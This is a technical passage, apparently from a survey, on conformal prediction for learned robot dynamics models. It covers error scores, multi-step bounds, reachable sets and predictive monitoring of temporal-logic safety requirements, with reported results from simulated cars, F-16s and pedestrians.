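In the extreme case of 13 calibration errors in twelve dimensions, a covariance matrix fitted to those errors gives them all the same score, 144/13 or about 11.1, whatever the data, so the threshold at δ = 0.1 is also 11.1. If the errors are normally distributed, a new case has about a 0.3% chance of scoring below that threshold, instead of 90%. The problem shrinks as the number of calibration cases grows relative to the number of dimensions, but coverage is still not exactly guaranteed.

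The usual remedy is to divide the held-out data again, fitting scales, covariances or shapes on one part and the threshold on the other. Meyer and Xu split the data in half. Marques and Berenson use 70% to decide where the model needs different thresholds and the other 30% to compute them. This is a problem for a robot with few recorded runs, because only the second part counts towards the minimum of 1/δ − 1 cases. An engineer can instead choose scales from physical knowledge, which requires no data.

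Lindemann and colleagues describe how to choose a score's parameters to make the region as small as possible. They write the quantile as the solution of a linear program so that a solver can search for these parameters. This search should also use the separate data. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) instead avoids splitting the data by applying full conformal prediction to the Mahalanobis distance, but the resulting regions can be non-convex, which complicates planning.

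### Angles and learned codes

Angles need their own error measure because they wrap around. If the model predicts a heading of 359° and the robot faces 1°, subtraction gives an error of 358°, but the actual error is 2°. For rotations in three dimensions, the analogous measure is the geodesic distance, the smallest rotation angle that brings one orientation into line with the other. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) uses a weighted combination of this angle and the position error of a head-worn camera.

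The engineer then has to decide how many centimetres of position error should count the same as one degree of angle error. The robot's geometry often provides a sensible value. On an arm that reaches 0.5 m, a one-degree rotation moves the tip by about 9 mm, so counting one degree as 9 mm is reasonable if the engineer cares about the tip's position.

Heading errors also spread a robot's possible positions along a curve. If the heading is uncertain by 30° either way, the possible positions after driving 1 m form an arc 1 m wide, with its ends 13 cm behind its middle. An ellipse around this arc includes a lot of floor where the robot can't be. *Lies We Can Trust* (Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson, 2025) therefore measures the error as the combined turn and displacement that would carry the predicted pose to the real one. An ellipsoid in these coordinates becomes a curved region on the floor. On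 a simulated and a real wheeled robot, these regions were smaller than those from methods that treat position and heading as an ordinary vector.

Latent world models predict compressed image codes, which are harder to handle because their coordinates have no units. Multiplying one coordinate by ten and dividing the weights that read it by ten would leave every later prediction the same but change the Euclidean distances between codes. The Mahalanobis distance does not change under such rescaling, but it can change under nonlinear transformations of the code. If the network leaves a change out of the code, such as the shine of a wet floor, no distance between codes can reveal it.

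*Pixels to Proofs* illustrates the problem with a planner that measures progress by the Euclidean distance between the current code and the code of a goal image. The paper lists this as a limitation because the distance treats all directions in the code as equally important. The planner succeeded in 84% to 94% of runs on three tasks but in only 52% when it had to push a T-shaped block into place. For safety, the system trains a classifier to recognise codes of images that violate a constraint and calibrates the classifier's threshold on such images, instead of trying to convert code distances into metres. A latent error score can still support an alarm, since the false-alarm bound doesn't depend on units, but the score's size is a poor guide to how dangerous the error is.

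### Irregular errors and several possible futures

Real errors are often neither spherical nor elliptical. Meyer and Xu propose a kernel score, which computes the Mahalanobis distance after a nonlinear transformation of the errors. It is low where calibration errors lie nearby or where a deviation follows a direction in which errors usually vary, so the region can bend with the data. They compared it with simpler scores on 10,000 simulated cases with two outputs, using a linear model and a neural network. The areas were:

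| Score | Linear model, 90% | Linear model, 99% | Neural network, 90% | Neural network, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (Bonferroni) | 4.09 | 6.72 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Ellipse | 2.83 | 6.30 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| Estimated density | 3.15 | 5.30 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Kernel score | 2.50 | 4.42 | 0.48 | 1.04 |

The kernel score gave the smallest region in every column, but improving the model reduced the region's size far more than improving the score. At 90%, replacing the linear model with the network shrank the ellipse by 81%, while keeping the linear model and replacing the ellipse with the kernel score shrank the region by 12%. Improving the dynamics model before refining the score therefore seems sensible. With the network at 99%, the ellipse was larger than the plain box. Extreme errors tend to occur in particular directions, and an ellipse expanded to cover them grows in all directions.

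On real datasets, the kernel region's volume ranged from about 90% of the ellipsoid's, with two outputs, to 12%, with four. The difference in width is less dramatic, since 12% of the volume in four dimensions corresponds to 59% of the width in each direction.

Irregularity is greatest when the future can take several distinct courses. Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, simulated a car that goes straight, turns left or turns right at an intersection, each with the same probability. Their predictor assumes a constant turning rate, so its errors after five seconds form three clusters. A circle large enough to hold 90% of the errors has to span all three. Their method works as follows:

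1. On one part of the calibration data, estimate the density of the errors and keep the densest areas that together hold a share 1 − δ.
2. Group these areas into clusters.
3. Fit the smallest ellipsoid, box or convex polygon around each cluster. Each shape has a function fₖ that is at most zero inside it. For an ellipsoid with centre c, this is (e − c)ᵀQ(e − c) − 1, where the matrix Q sets the axes. For a polygon, it is the largest value of Aⱼe − bⱼ over its sides.
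4. Rescale the functions with factors αₖ to make them comparable, and take the smallest value as the score, because an error only has to lie in one of the shapes.
5. Compute the threshold on the rest of the calibration data.

The polygons had 69% less area than the circle, the ellipses 67% less and the boxes 59% less. In a second test, the team predicted the altitude and pitch angle of a simulated F16 fighter jet. The regions were 32% to 61% smaller than the circle, partly because the templates are better suited to the mixed units. Simple convex shapes are also practical because a motion planner can avoid a polygon much more easily than an arbitrary density contour.

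The smaller region is also a better alarm, because a car that leaves the road between two exits is inside the circle but outside all three polygons. Neither region, however, detects a car that signals left and turns right, because the method applies the same three shapes to every prediction. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a separate interval for the robustness of a temporal-logic requirement under each course of action, so that one wide interval doesn't hide a dangerous course.

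If the dynamics model can generate samples, the engineer can instead build the prediction region from balls around sampled next states. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana et al., 2025) compared nine methods on 13 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. The basic version of this sample-based method tended to give the largest regions, since some samples fall in improbable places and balls fill high-dimensional space poorly. Density-based scores gave the smallest regions, and boxes were larger because they ignore or only partly use the dependence between outputs. Methods that draw samples for every prediction typically took 100 to 200 times as long as the simple ones, which could make them too slow for a robot that predicts many times per second.

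### When a wider region silences the alarm

A weakness of all the fixed shapes is that they are equally large in easy and difficult states. Marques and Berenson measured the effect in a simulation where slippery areas amplify a robot's motion and the model knows only the normal floor. At a target of 90%, a single scale for all states gave regions with 40 to 53 times the ideal volume on the normal floor (about 2.6 times the ideal width in each of four dimensions). On the slippery floor, the same scale covered only 62% to 72% of outcomes. Separate scales for groups of similar speeds, actions and camera views covered 90% to 94% on both floors, with typical volumes at most 15% above the ideal. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* reports a similar gap for a fixed score on head-worn cameras. Coverage was at the nominal level in three quarters of the cases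 but only about 60% in the remaining quarter.

Dividing the error by a predicted spread adapts the alarm threshold more smoothly and makes the alarm more sensitive where the model is usually accurate. If the predicted spread during cruising is a sixth of the spread during braking, an error one sixth as large is enough to raise an alarm during cruising, so a small mismatch can be detected before the vehicle brakes.

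The effect reverses in unfamiliar states. Suppose the network predicts a spread of 0.03 m/s for every dry braking step and the threshold on the ratio is 2, which gives the earlier limit of 0.06 m/s. The robot then reaches a floor that looks unlike anything in its data, and the network raises the predicted spread to 0.12 m/s. The limit becomes 0.24 m/s, so the error of 0.2 m/s from wet braking no longer raises an alarm. This is reasonable for a shield, because a wider region makes the robot keep a larger distance, but it is a failure for a mismatch detector, because the engineer most wants an alarm in unfamiliar states.

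Marques and Berenson's calibration data include simulated slippery floors, so large errors on those floors are normal and don't count as mismatch. By contrast, a network that predicts a large spread for a state unlike its data is only extrapolating, and no calibration errors support that spread.

The negative log-density behaves differently even with the same network. For a normal distribution with spread σ, it equals e²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant. The second term penalises the model for being unsure, and so limits how far the region can widen:

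| Predicted spread (m/s) | Alarm limit, error over spread (m/s) | Alarm limit, negative log-density (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.24 | 0.48 | every outcome raises an alarm |

Both columns use the same dry calibration data and have the same bound on false alarms. With the density score, wet braking raises an alarm at a predicted spread of 0.12 m/s, and the region is empty at 0.24 m/s. Dheur and colleagues observed such empty regions in a toy example and treated them as a defect, because coverage fails for uncertain inputs. A planner can't use an empty region, but a detector can treat it as a warning that the model is unreliable for that input.

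Some systems measure spread by ensemble disagreement, which is how far the predictions of several trained models differ. When the prediction error is divided by disagreement, a large disagreement can suppress an alarm, as any other large spread can. Disagreement alone can't bound the next state because it is computed without the observed outcome, but it can warn of an unfamiliar state before the robot acts. The models may still all make the same wrong prediction, for example when a wet floor looks dry.

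*Safety Beyond the Training Data* shows that the learned spread can be too large or too small. The paper scores every calibration error with the covariance matrix predicted for the new state. Doubling that matrix lowers the scores and the threshold by the same factor, so the network determines only the ellipsoid's shape. Its size depends on the calibration errors, with nearby ones given more weight. Far from all data, the threshold can become infinite, and then no error can trigger an alarm. Yet when a simulated car started outside the training data, the first errors fell outside the ellipsoids. Later errors fell inside as new ones joined the calibration set. An alarm based on these regions would therefore have sounded at first and then stopped, although the physics had not changed back.

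The adaptive shape helped somewhat in planning. In ten runs with altered steering and acceleration outside the training data, the car's closest distance to the obstacle averaged 1.46 m with ellipsoids and 1.38 m with balls. The ball version failed once and the ellipsoid version never failed, but ten runs are too few to show a difference between them.

One remedy is to use an adaptive region for planning, an error score with fixed scales for the alarm, and a separate test for unfamiliar states. *Pixels to Proofs* tests for unfamiliar states by fitting an ellipsoid to the calibration codes themselves, setting its size with a conformal threshold, and requiring planned states to stay inside. On its own, the test did little for safety. When the planner ignored prediction errors, adding the test raised the share of safe runs from 25% to 31% on a cube-moving task but lowered it from 78% to 69% on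 a rope task. With both the test and calibrated error regions, the shares were 94% and 100%.

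## Error bounds over several future steps

A one-step alarm checks each prediction a tenth of a second after the model makes it. A planner has to look further ahead. If a robot takes half a second to stop, the planner needs to predict where it will be half a second from now. The usual way to predict over a horizon of H steps is to have the model predict the next state, feed that prediction back in as the current state, and repeat. From the second step on, every prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

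### How errors compound

In the first 0.1 s of wet braking, the model's speed is wrong by 0.2 m/s and its position by 1 cm. After five steps, the position is wrong by 25 cm rather than 5 cm, because each step's speed error adds to the position error at every later step.

The general bound uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof. Let eₖ be the error after k steps, and suppose the model's one-step error from a real state never exceeds ε. The model turns the existing error eₖ into at most L·eₖ and adds at most ε of its own, so eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε. Starting from e₀ = 0, the error after H steps is at most

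ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 ε | 8.8 ε | 10 ε |
| 1 | 5 ε | 20 ε | 200 ε |
| 1.05 | 5.5 ε | 33 ε | about 346,000 ε |
| 1.1 | 6.1 ε | 57 ε | about 1.9 billion ε |

L is about 1.05 for the braking robot if metres and metres per second count equally. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L > 1 as typical of chaotic systems and of manipulation tasks with a lot of contact. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a multi-step bound for models that predict distributions over states.

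The proof requires a bound ε that holds at every step. The conformal threshold C holds for 95% of steps on average, so it cannot simply replace ε. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed probability that all errors stay below C is 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0. A much smaller δ would fix this, but the bound would still assume the worst case, in which every error acts in the most harmful direction. When L is well above 1, such a bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

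### Calibrating each horizon directly

The alternative is to measure the compounded error. For each calibration run, the engineer starts the model at the first recorded state, gives it the recorded actions, lets it predict all H steps without correction, and records the error at each step. The threshold for horizon h is the p-th smallest h-step error across the calibration runs. This method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant because the measured errors already include the compounding.

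This works whether the model predicts one step at a time from its own predictions or all H steps at once. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* that a chain of short predictions is still one fixed function from the initial state to the whole trajectory.

Predicting all steps at once can still make the regions smaller. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), a multi-step model had lower errors than a one-step model on a simulated lunar lander. The paper also bounds the error in predicted total reward by two terms. For a horizon of H steps, the multi-step model shrinks one term by a factor of H/2, or 10 when H is 20, and leaves the other unchanged. When L is below 1, errors compound only mildly, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* treats the choice between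 one-step and multi-step models as an empirical question.

Predicting over several steps can also reveal mismatches that a one-step check misses. On the damp floor, where braking falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s², the speed error is 0.05 m/s after one step, below the threshold of 0.06, and 0.10 m/s after two. If the normal errors on a dry floor are independent from step to step, they partly cancel, so the two-step threshold is only about 0.06 × √2, or 0.085 m/s, and the damp floor triggers an alarm. If the normal errors keep the same sign throughout a run, the threshold doubles to 0.12 m/s and the mismatch still goes undetected.

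### Splitting the budget over H steps

When each horizon has its own 95% threshold, the chance that a whole run stays within all of them can be below 95%. If misses were independent across 20 steps, only 36% of runs would stay within every threshold.

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) solves this by applying the Bonferroni correction to time steps instead of coordinates. Each of the H steps gets a miscoverage of δ/H, so by the union bound the chance of any miss is at most H × δ/H = δ.

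In tests on artificial series with a horizon of five steps and 1,000 calibration series, the method achieved joint coverage of 91% to 95% against a target of 90%. A network trained to output quantiles directly reached 57% to 67%, and one that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off units stayed below 6%. Both produced narrower intervals, evidently too narrow to reach the target.

Splitting the error budget over a long horizon requires many calibration runs. A finite threshold at level δ/H needs at least H/δ − 1 runs, which is 3,999 for δ = 0.05 and H = 200. At ten steps per second, each run takes 20 s, so the calibration set requires 22 hours of driving. If the engineer also bounds each coordinate of the state separately, as Hashemi, Qin and colleagues do, a quadcopter with twelve coordinates needs 47,999 runs.

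### One score for the whole run

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the split by giving each run a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_H R_H),

where R_h is the error at step h and α_h is a positive weight. If R is at most C, then every R_h is at most C/α_h, so one threshold bounds all steps at once. There is only one score per run, so the horizon drops out of the data requirement.

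| Horizon | Minimum runs, δ/H per step | Minimum runs, single score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 399 | 19 |
| 200 | 3,999 | 19 |

Nineteen runs are only enough for a finite bound, and the actual coverage still varies a lot between calibration sets of that size.

The weights matter because errors grow with the horizon. With equal weights, errors at the last steps would almost entirely determine C, and the region at the first step would be as wide as the region at the last. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore choose the weights that minimise the 1 − δ quantile of R on a separate set of runs. The weights must sum to one. Otherwise, the solver could make C arbitrarily small by scaling down all the weights together, without changing any radius C/α_h.

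This problem contains a maximum and a quantile, neither of which a solver can handle directly. For the maximum, the researchers require R to be at least α_h R_h at every step. An exact encoding would also need yes-or-no variables to mark the step with the largest value, but they prove that leaving these out doesn't change the optimum, because the minimisation already pushes R down. Writing the quantile as a linear program would put one minimisation inside another, so they replace the inner one with its optimality conditions. These are linear, except that at least one variable in certain pairs must be zero. The requirements on these pairs are called complementarity constraints and give the method its name. In the pedestrian test below, solving the problem took about 0.2 s.

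That test used simulated pedestrians, with 20 predictions covering 2.5 s. Fifty runs were used to set the weights and 596 to set the threshold. The weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, so the last region's radius was about 18 times that of the first. A second test predicted the altitude of a simulated F16 over 25 steps. The target coverage in both tests was 95%, and the figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

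| Test | Joint coverage, δ/H per step | Joint coverage, single score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| F16 altitude, 25 steps | 99.3% | 95.3% |

With the split budget, the regions missed about one pedestrian run in 200 when one in 20 was allowed. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the region sizes without giving a percentage and call the single-score regions "significantly smaller". They report a bigger improvement for the pedestrians than for the F16 and attribute the difference to the pedestrians' longer tail of rare large errors. With about 600 calibration runs, a per-step level of 99.75% selects the largest error at each step, so a single erratic pedestrian can determine the radius.

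The size of the reduction also depends on how strongly errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose position errors in the plane are normally distributed and the horizon is 20 steps. The single score halves the area of every region if the errors rise and fall together over the whole run, but reduces it by less than 1% if they are independent from step to step. Errors compound, so a prediction that is wrong early usually stays wrong, and robots should be closer to the first case.

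In the F16 test, using 400 runs instead of 100 to set the weights made the regions slightly smaller, but coverage varied more between splits because fewer runs were left to set the threshold.

### Why the whole run is the unit

All these counts are of whole runs, because the time steps within a run are not exchangeable. Whole runs are exchangeable if their initial states are drawn independently from the same distribution and they use the same controller under the same conditions.

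An engineer might cut one long recording into overlapping windows. A run of 4,198 steps contains 3,999 windows of 200 steps, exactly the number the split budget requires. But the run lasts only seven minutes, neighbouring windows share 199 steps, and only 20 windows fit without overlap. Even those 20 share the same floor, battery and tyres. If the floor was unusually dry that day, all 3,999 errors will be too small, and the threshold will be too low for the next run.

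*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls calibration on whole series strong but restrictive, because it assumes many similar, independent series. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) develops an alternative for a single recording. It uses rolling windows and assumes the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Under further conditions, it bounds how far coverage can fall below the target, and the bound depends on the horizon and how much of the past the predictor uses. The method may suit a machine that repeats the same motion all day, but it doesn't suit a single braking run, because the speed falls steadily.

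The unit can also be a task. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* assumes that each new planning problem comes from a fixed distribution. A threshold calibrated on short trips across an empty hall would therefore not carry over to long trips through a crowded one.

### Reachable sets for learned models

The regions so far surround one predicted run. A reachable set, or flowpipe, contains the runs from a whole set of possible starting states, so an engineer can check before deployment whether any of them is likely to reach an unsafe state. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues compute one in four steps:

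1. Record or simulate runs from random starting states.
2. Train a neural network, the surrogate model, to predict the whole run from its starting state.
3. Compute a set that contains the network's outputs for every allowed starting state. Exact methods are slow and faster ones return a larger set than necessary, but dividing the starting states into small groups helps with both problems.
4. Widen this set in each coordinate and at each time step by a conformal bound on the network's error.

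Suppose the robot starts braking at a speed between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. The dry-floor model gives stopping distances between 0.45 and 0.55 m. If the conformal bound on its error is 3 cm, the prediction set runs from 0.42 to 0.58 m, and a stopping distance of about 1 m on a wet floor lies far outside it.

The 2023 method splits the budget over every coordinate and time step. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) avoid the split by using the largest weighted error as the score, and they learn the weights α₁, α₂, … while training the network. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error, which can leave a few very large errors, and those determine the conformal bound. They instead estimate the quantile q of the score and train the network to minimise q(1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + …), the sum of the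 error bounds over all coordinates and steps. This controls the size of the region more directly than minimising q with weights that sum to one. They also penalise a large Lipschitz constant, because a network that stretches small differences in the starting state produces a reachable set too large to be useful. The method can add a margin to cover a limited difference between the simulator and reality.

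Their network predicts the whole run at once, which keeps errors from compounding but takes longer to train. For twelve coordinates and 200 steps, it needs 2,400 outputs, and accurately computing the reachable set of a network that large can become infeasible. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) keeps the networks small over long horizons by using principal component analysis, which describes each run as a mixture of a few typical patterns.

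### Diffusion models in planning

A diffusion model generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It can produce a whole plan at once and can generate several different routes to the same goal. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, use conformal prediction both during and after training. They add a quantile of the differences between generated and expert trajectories to the training loss, which discourages large errors. After training, they calibrate an interval for the reward a planned trajectory earns.

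The calibrated interval therefore bounds the reward, not the states. A robot could stray far from its predicted path and still earn a reward inside the interval. The interval also covers fewer rewards than stated. With δ = 0.1, it runs from about the 10th to the 90th percentile of the calibration rewards, so it covers about 80% of new rewards instead of the stated 90%.

In six of nine simulated tasks, the intervals were narrower than those from the same kind of planner without the quantile term. The width fell from 25.4 to 21.7 in a small maze but rose from 9.1 to 10.2 in a medium one. The average reward in the medium maze was 128.5, below the interval's lower end of 132.8, presumably because a few failed runs pulled the average down. An interval that leaves out the worst tenth of runs is a poor safety measure. Sun and colleagues did not test the method on real robots.

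*Safe Planning with Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate the calibration scores themselves. The model learns how prediction errors depend on a condition that varies between deployments, and produces as many artificial scores as the planner needs. This removes the shortage of runs, but the accuracy of the scores depends on the diffusion model, so the method enlarges its regions to allow for the difference between generated and real scores. In simulated crowds, the planner met its safety target under several kinds of shift, while an earlier conformal planner violated the safety requirement more often.

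## Monitoring temporal-logic specifications: direct and indirect bounds

Checking whether a robot will keep its distance from the wall takes more than bounds on its future positions and speeds. A predictive monitor computes the robustness value of the predicted run and needs a limit on how far the true value can fall below it. Lindemann and colleagues give two ways to obtain this limit in their work on runtime verification. The direct method calibrates the robustness value itself. The indirect method first bounds the future states, then computes the lowest robustness value possible within those bounds. Both work with any model that predicts trajectories, and the engineer can change the requirement without retraining the model.

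### Calibrating the robustness value

Let ρ be the robustness value of the real run and ρ̂ that of the predicted run, which consists of the states observed so far followed by the model's predictions. The direct method has four steps:

1. Cut each calibration run at the time t at which the monitor will later make its judgement, predict the rest, and compute ρ̂.
2. Compute ρ from the complete recording. The nonconformity score is ρ̂ − ρ.
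3. Compute the bound C from these scores as usual.
4. During operation, certify the run if ρ̂ > C.

The score is signed, so only optimistic errors increase C. If the model is too pessimistic on nearly every run, C is negative.

By the rank argument, ρ̂ − ρ is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. When this bound holds, ρ is at least ρ̂ − C, so if ρ̂ > C, ρ is positive and the run satisfies the formula.

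For the robot that starts braking 1.2 m from the wall, ρ̂ is 0.40 m. If C is 0.25 m, the monitor certifies the run. It also gives a lower bound of 0.15 m on the robustness value, so the robot should stay at least 0.45 m from the wall.

On the wet floor ρ is −0.10 m, so the score is 0.50 m and the certificate is wrong. If all calibration runs took place on a dry floor, the theorem doesn't apply to this run. The monitor can still withdraw the certificate because it repeats the prediction as observations arrive. After 0.25 s of wet braking, the robot is 0.76 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. The dry-floor model now predicts a stop at 0.48 m, which lowers ρ̂ to 0.18 m. If C is still 0.25 m, the monitor no longer certifies the run. But the engineer has to calibrate C separately for each t, and C usually shrinks as less of the run remains to predict. If C were 0.15 m by then, the monitor would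 keep the wrong certificate a little longer.

Once the run is over, comparing its score with C gives a mismatch test for the whole run, with a false-alarm rate of at most δ. This test ignores prediction errors that don't affect the requirement, such as a wrong speed prediction far from the wall.

Lindemann and colleagues also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor would still certify a run. This δ is the conformal p-value of ρ̂ among the calibration scores. For example, if ρ̂ is 0.40 m and two of 99 calibration runs had optimistic errors at least that large, the p-value is 0.03. The chance that a run both gets a p-value of 0.03 or less and violates the requirement is at most 3%. This is not the probability that the current run will violate the requirement.

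### Bounding the states first

The indirect method looks H steps ahead and works as follows:

1. For each future step, compute a radius around the predicted state, such that all H real states lie within their radii with probability at least 1 − δ. Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound for this.
2. For each predicate and each future step, find the lowest value of h anywhere inside the region. For steps already observed, use the actual value.
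3. Combine these worst-case values by the usual rules, with a minimum for "and" and "always" and a maximum for "or" and "eventually".
4. Certify the run if the result is positive.

If h is convex, an optimiser can efficiently find the lowest value in step 2. Otherwise, a Lipschitz constant L for h gives a lower bound, because h can't fall more than L times the radius below its predicted value. For example, L is 1 when h is the distance to a wall.

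The guarantee holds because all future states lie in their regions with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, every predicate's real value is at least its worst-case value. Minimums and maximums never fall when their inputs rise, so the inequality carries over from the predicates to the whole formula. If the worst-case result is positive, ρ is therefore positive too. "Not" would break this argument because flipping the sign turns a lower bound into an upper one. The method therefore first rewrites the formula without negations, which is always possible. For instance, "not always at least 0.3 m away" becomes "eventually closer than 0.3 m", with h = 0.3 − d.

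In the wall example, the predicted distance never falls below 0.70 m. If the radius at the last steps is 0.45 m, the robot could come within 0.25 m of the wall. The worst-case robustness is then −0.05 m, so the indirect method doesn't certify a run that the direct method certifies.

Part of this extra caution comes from the union bound, and scoring each run by its largest weighted error would remove that part. But the radius would still grow with harmless errors, such as stopping too far from the wall. Such errors don't count toward the direct score.

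Different predicates may also have worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, every speed satisfies the requirement "faster than 1 m/s or slower than 1.2 m/s". If the predicted speed is 1.1 m/s and the radius is 0.3 m/s, the first predicate could be as low as −0.2 (at 0.8 m/s), and so could the second (at 1.4 m/s). The maximum of these two lower bounds is −0.2, so the indirect method does not certify the requirement.

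In return, the indirect method shows which requirement is at risk and when. If the specification also includes the earlier requirement that the robot be "eventually slower than 0.1 m/s within one second", and the radius for speed is 0.06 m/s, the worst-case values are −0.05 for the distance and +0.04 for the speed. Only the distance requirement is at risk, and only near the end of the run. The direct method returns a single number for the conjunction. The indirect method's state regions also don't depend on the formula. When all states lie inside them, the worst-case values are correct for every formula, so an engineer can check a hundred requirements without recalibrating or lowering δ.

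### An aircraft and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues compared both methods on a simulated F-16 that performs a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, predicted the altitude from past altitudes alone. They used 1,520 flights for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05.

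With the direct method, 96 of the 100 test flights had a score within C, close to the target of 95. Neither method certified a flight that went on to violate the requirement. The indirect method gave clearly lower robustness estimates because its bounds use a higher rank. The direct bound is the 5,397th smallest of 5,680 scores. With δ/200 per step, the indirect method needs the 5,680th smallest, so every radius equals the worst error at that step in the calibration set.

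The second study used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which two neural-network controllers steered a car through a long left turn. One controller imitates an expert. The other uses a control barrier function, which defines a safe set of states and the actions that keep the car inside it. The first requirement limits the car's deviation from the lane centre to 2.25 after ten seconds of driving. Under the second, whenever the deviation reaches 1.25, a five-second period below that level must begin within five seconds. Each controller had 700 training, 200 calibration and 100 test runs. CARLA runs in real time, which made data slow to collect, so the researchers tested only the direct method.

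| Requirement | Controller | Test runs with a score within C | Certified but violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation limit | imitation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Deviation limit | barrier function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Return to the centre | imitation | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Return to the centre | barrier function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

With 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, a scatter of nearly three percentage points around 95% is normal, so the 92% result is not concerning. The same predictors were used for both requirements.

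### Certified and violated

Lindemann and colleagues' theorem states that if ρ̂ > C, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. A footnote in the paper specifies that its probabilities are unconditional, so with δ = 0.05, the proof doesn't show that at least 95% of certified runs are safe.

A run that is certified and then violates the formula has ρ̂ above C and ρ at or below zero, so its score exceeds C. Scores exceed C with probability at most δ. Therefore

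P(certified and violated) ≤ δ.

The violation rate among certified runs is this joint probability divided by the share of runs that the monitor certifies:

P(violated, given certified) ≤ δ / P(certified).

At δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 5% if the monitor certifies every run, 10% if it certifies half, and 50% if it certifies a tenth. If it certifies one run in twenty or fewer, the right-hand side is at least 100%, so the bound is uninformative. The indirect method has the same limitation.

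Suppose a robot usually approaches the wall too fast. Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor rightly withholds a certificate from 940. It certifies the other 60, but in 40 of those the prediction is far too optimistic and the robot comes too close to the wall. The joint error rate is 4%, which the guarantee allows, even though two-thirds of the certificates are wrong.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) contains a milder case, with recorded traffic and δ = 0.10. For one safety requirement, a baseline method certified only 0.1% of time steps, and 24% of those certificates were wrong. The joint error rate, the share of all time steps that were wrongly certified, was about 0.02%, far below the permitted 10%. The 24% is a rough figure because it rests on a few dozen time steps, but it shows that the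 joint error rate can be low in practice even when a much larger share of certificates is wrong.

Engineers who want to know the error rate among certified runs have to measure it separately. They can fix C, collect fresh runs, keep the certified ones and count violations. If 59 independent certified runs contain no violations, the rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Collecting that many can take a long time if the monitor rarely certifies a run.

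### Predicting a range of robustness values

Both methods start from a single predicted trajectory and subtract a margin. The direct margin is the same in every state, although the future is much less certain from some states than from others. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) train a network to predict a range of robustness values from the current state, without first predicting a trajectory. They call this quantitative predictive monitoring.

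The training data come from sampling many states, simulating 50 random futures from each, and computing the robustness value of every future. The network learns three quantiles of these values: the median and the levels δ/2 and 1 − δ/2. For the two outer quantiles, its loss function penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. For the 5% quantile, predicting too high is penalized 19 times as much per unit as predicting too low, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is one with 5% of the outcomes below it.

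The network's interval has no guarantee of its own, so conformalized quantile regression corrects it. If the interval runs from a to b and the observed value is y, the score is the larger of a − y and y − b. The score is positive when y lies outside the interval and negative when it lies inside. The correction moves both ends outwards by C, the threshold computed from these scores as usual, or inwards if C is negative. The monitor classifies the state as safe if the corrected interval lies above zero, unsafe if it lies below zero, and uncertain if it contains zero. Evaluating the network takes microseconds on a graphics processor.

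The benchmark covered automated anaesthesia, a heated tank, buildings with two to eight heated rooms, and networks of two to six genes that repress each other. At δ = 0.1, the monitors misclassified fewer than 4% of states in nearly all cases. They usually marked fewer than 10% as uncertain, but marked around 30% in a few models where many states were close to violating the specification. The intervals were on average 34% wider than the range that held 90% of simulated outcomes, and in the worst case, anaesthesia, they were 170% wider.

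Training alone took 100,000 simulated futures for a model of two heated rooms, and generating the data for the largest models took about 20 hours. Each new formula requires a new network, which took between 30 minutes and six hours to train. Data generation and training happen before deployment, but the time they take makes the method unsuitable when requirements change during a mission.

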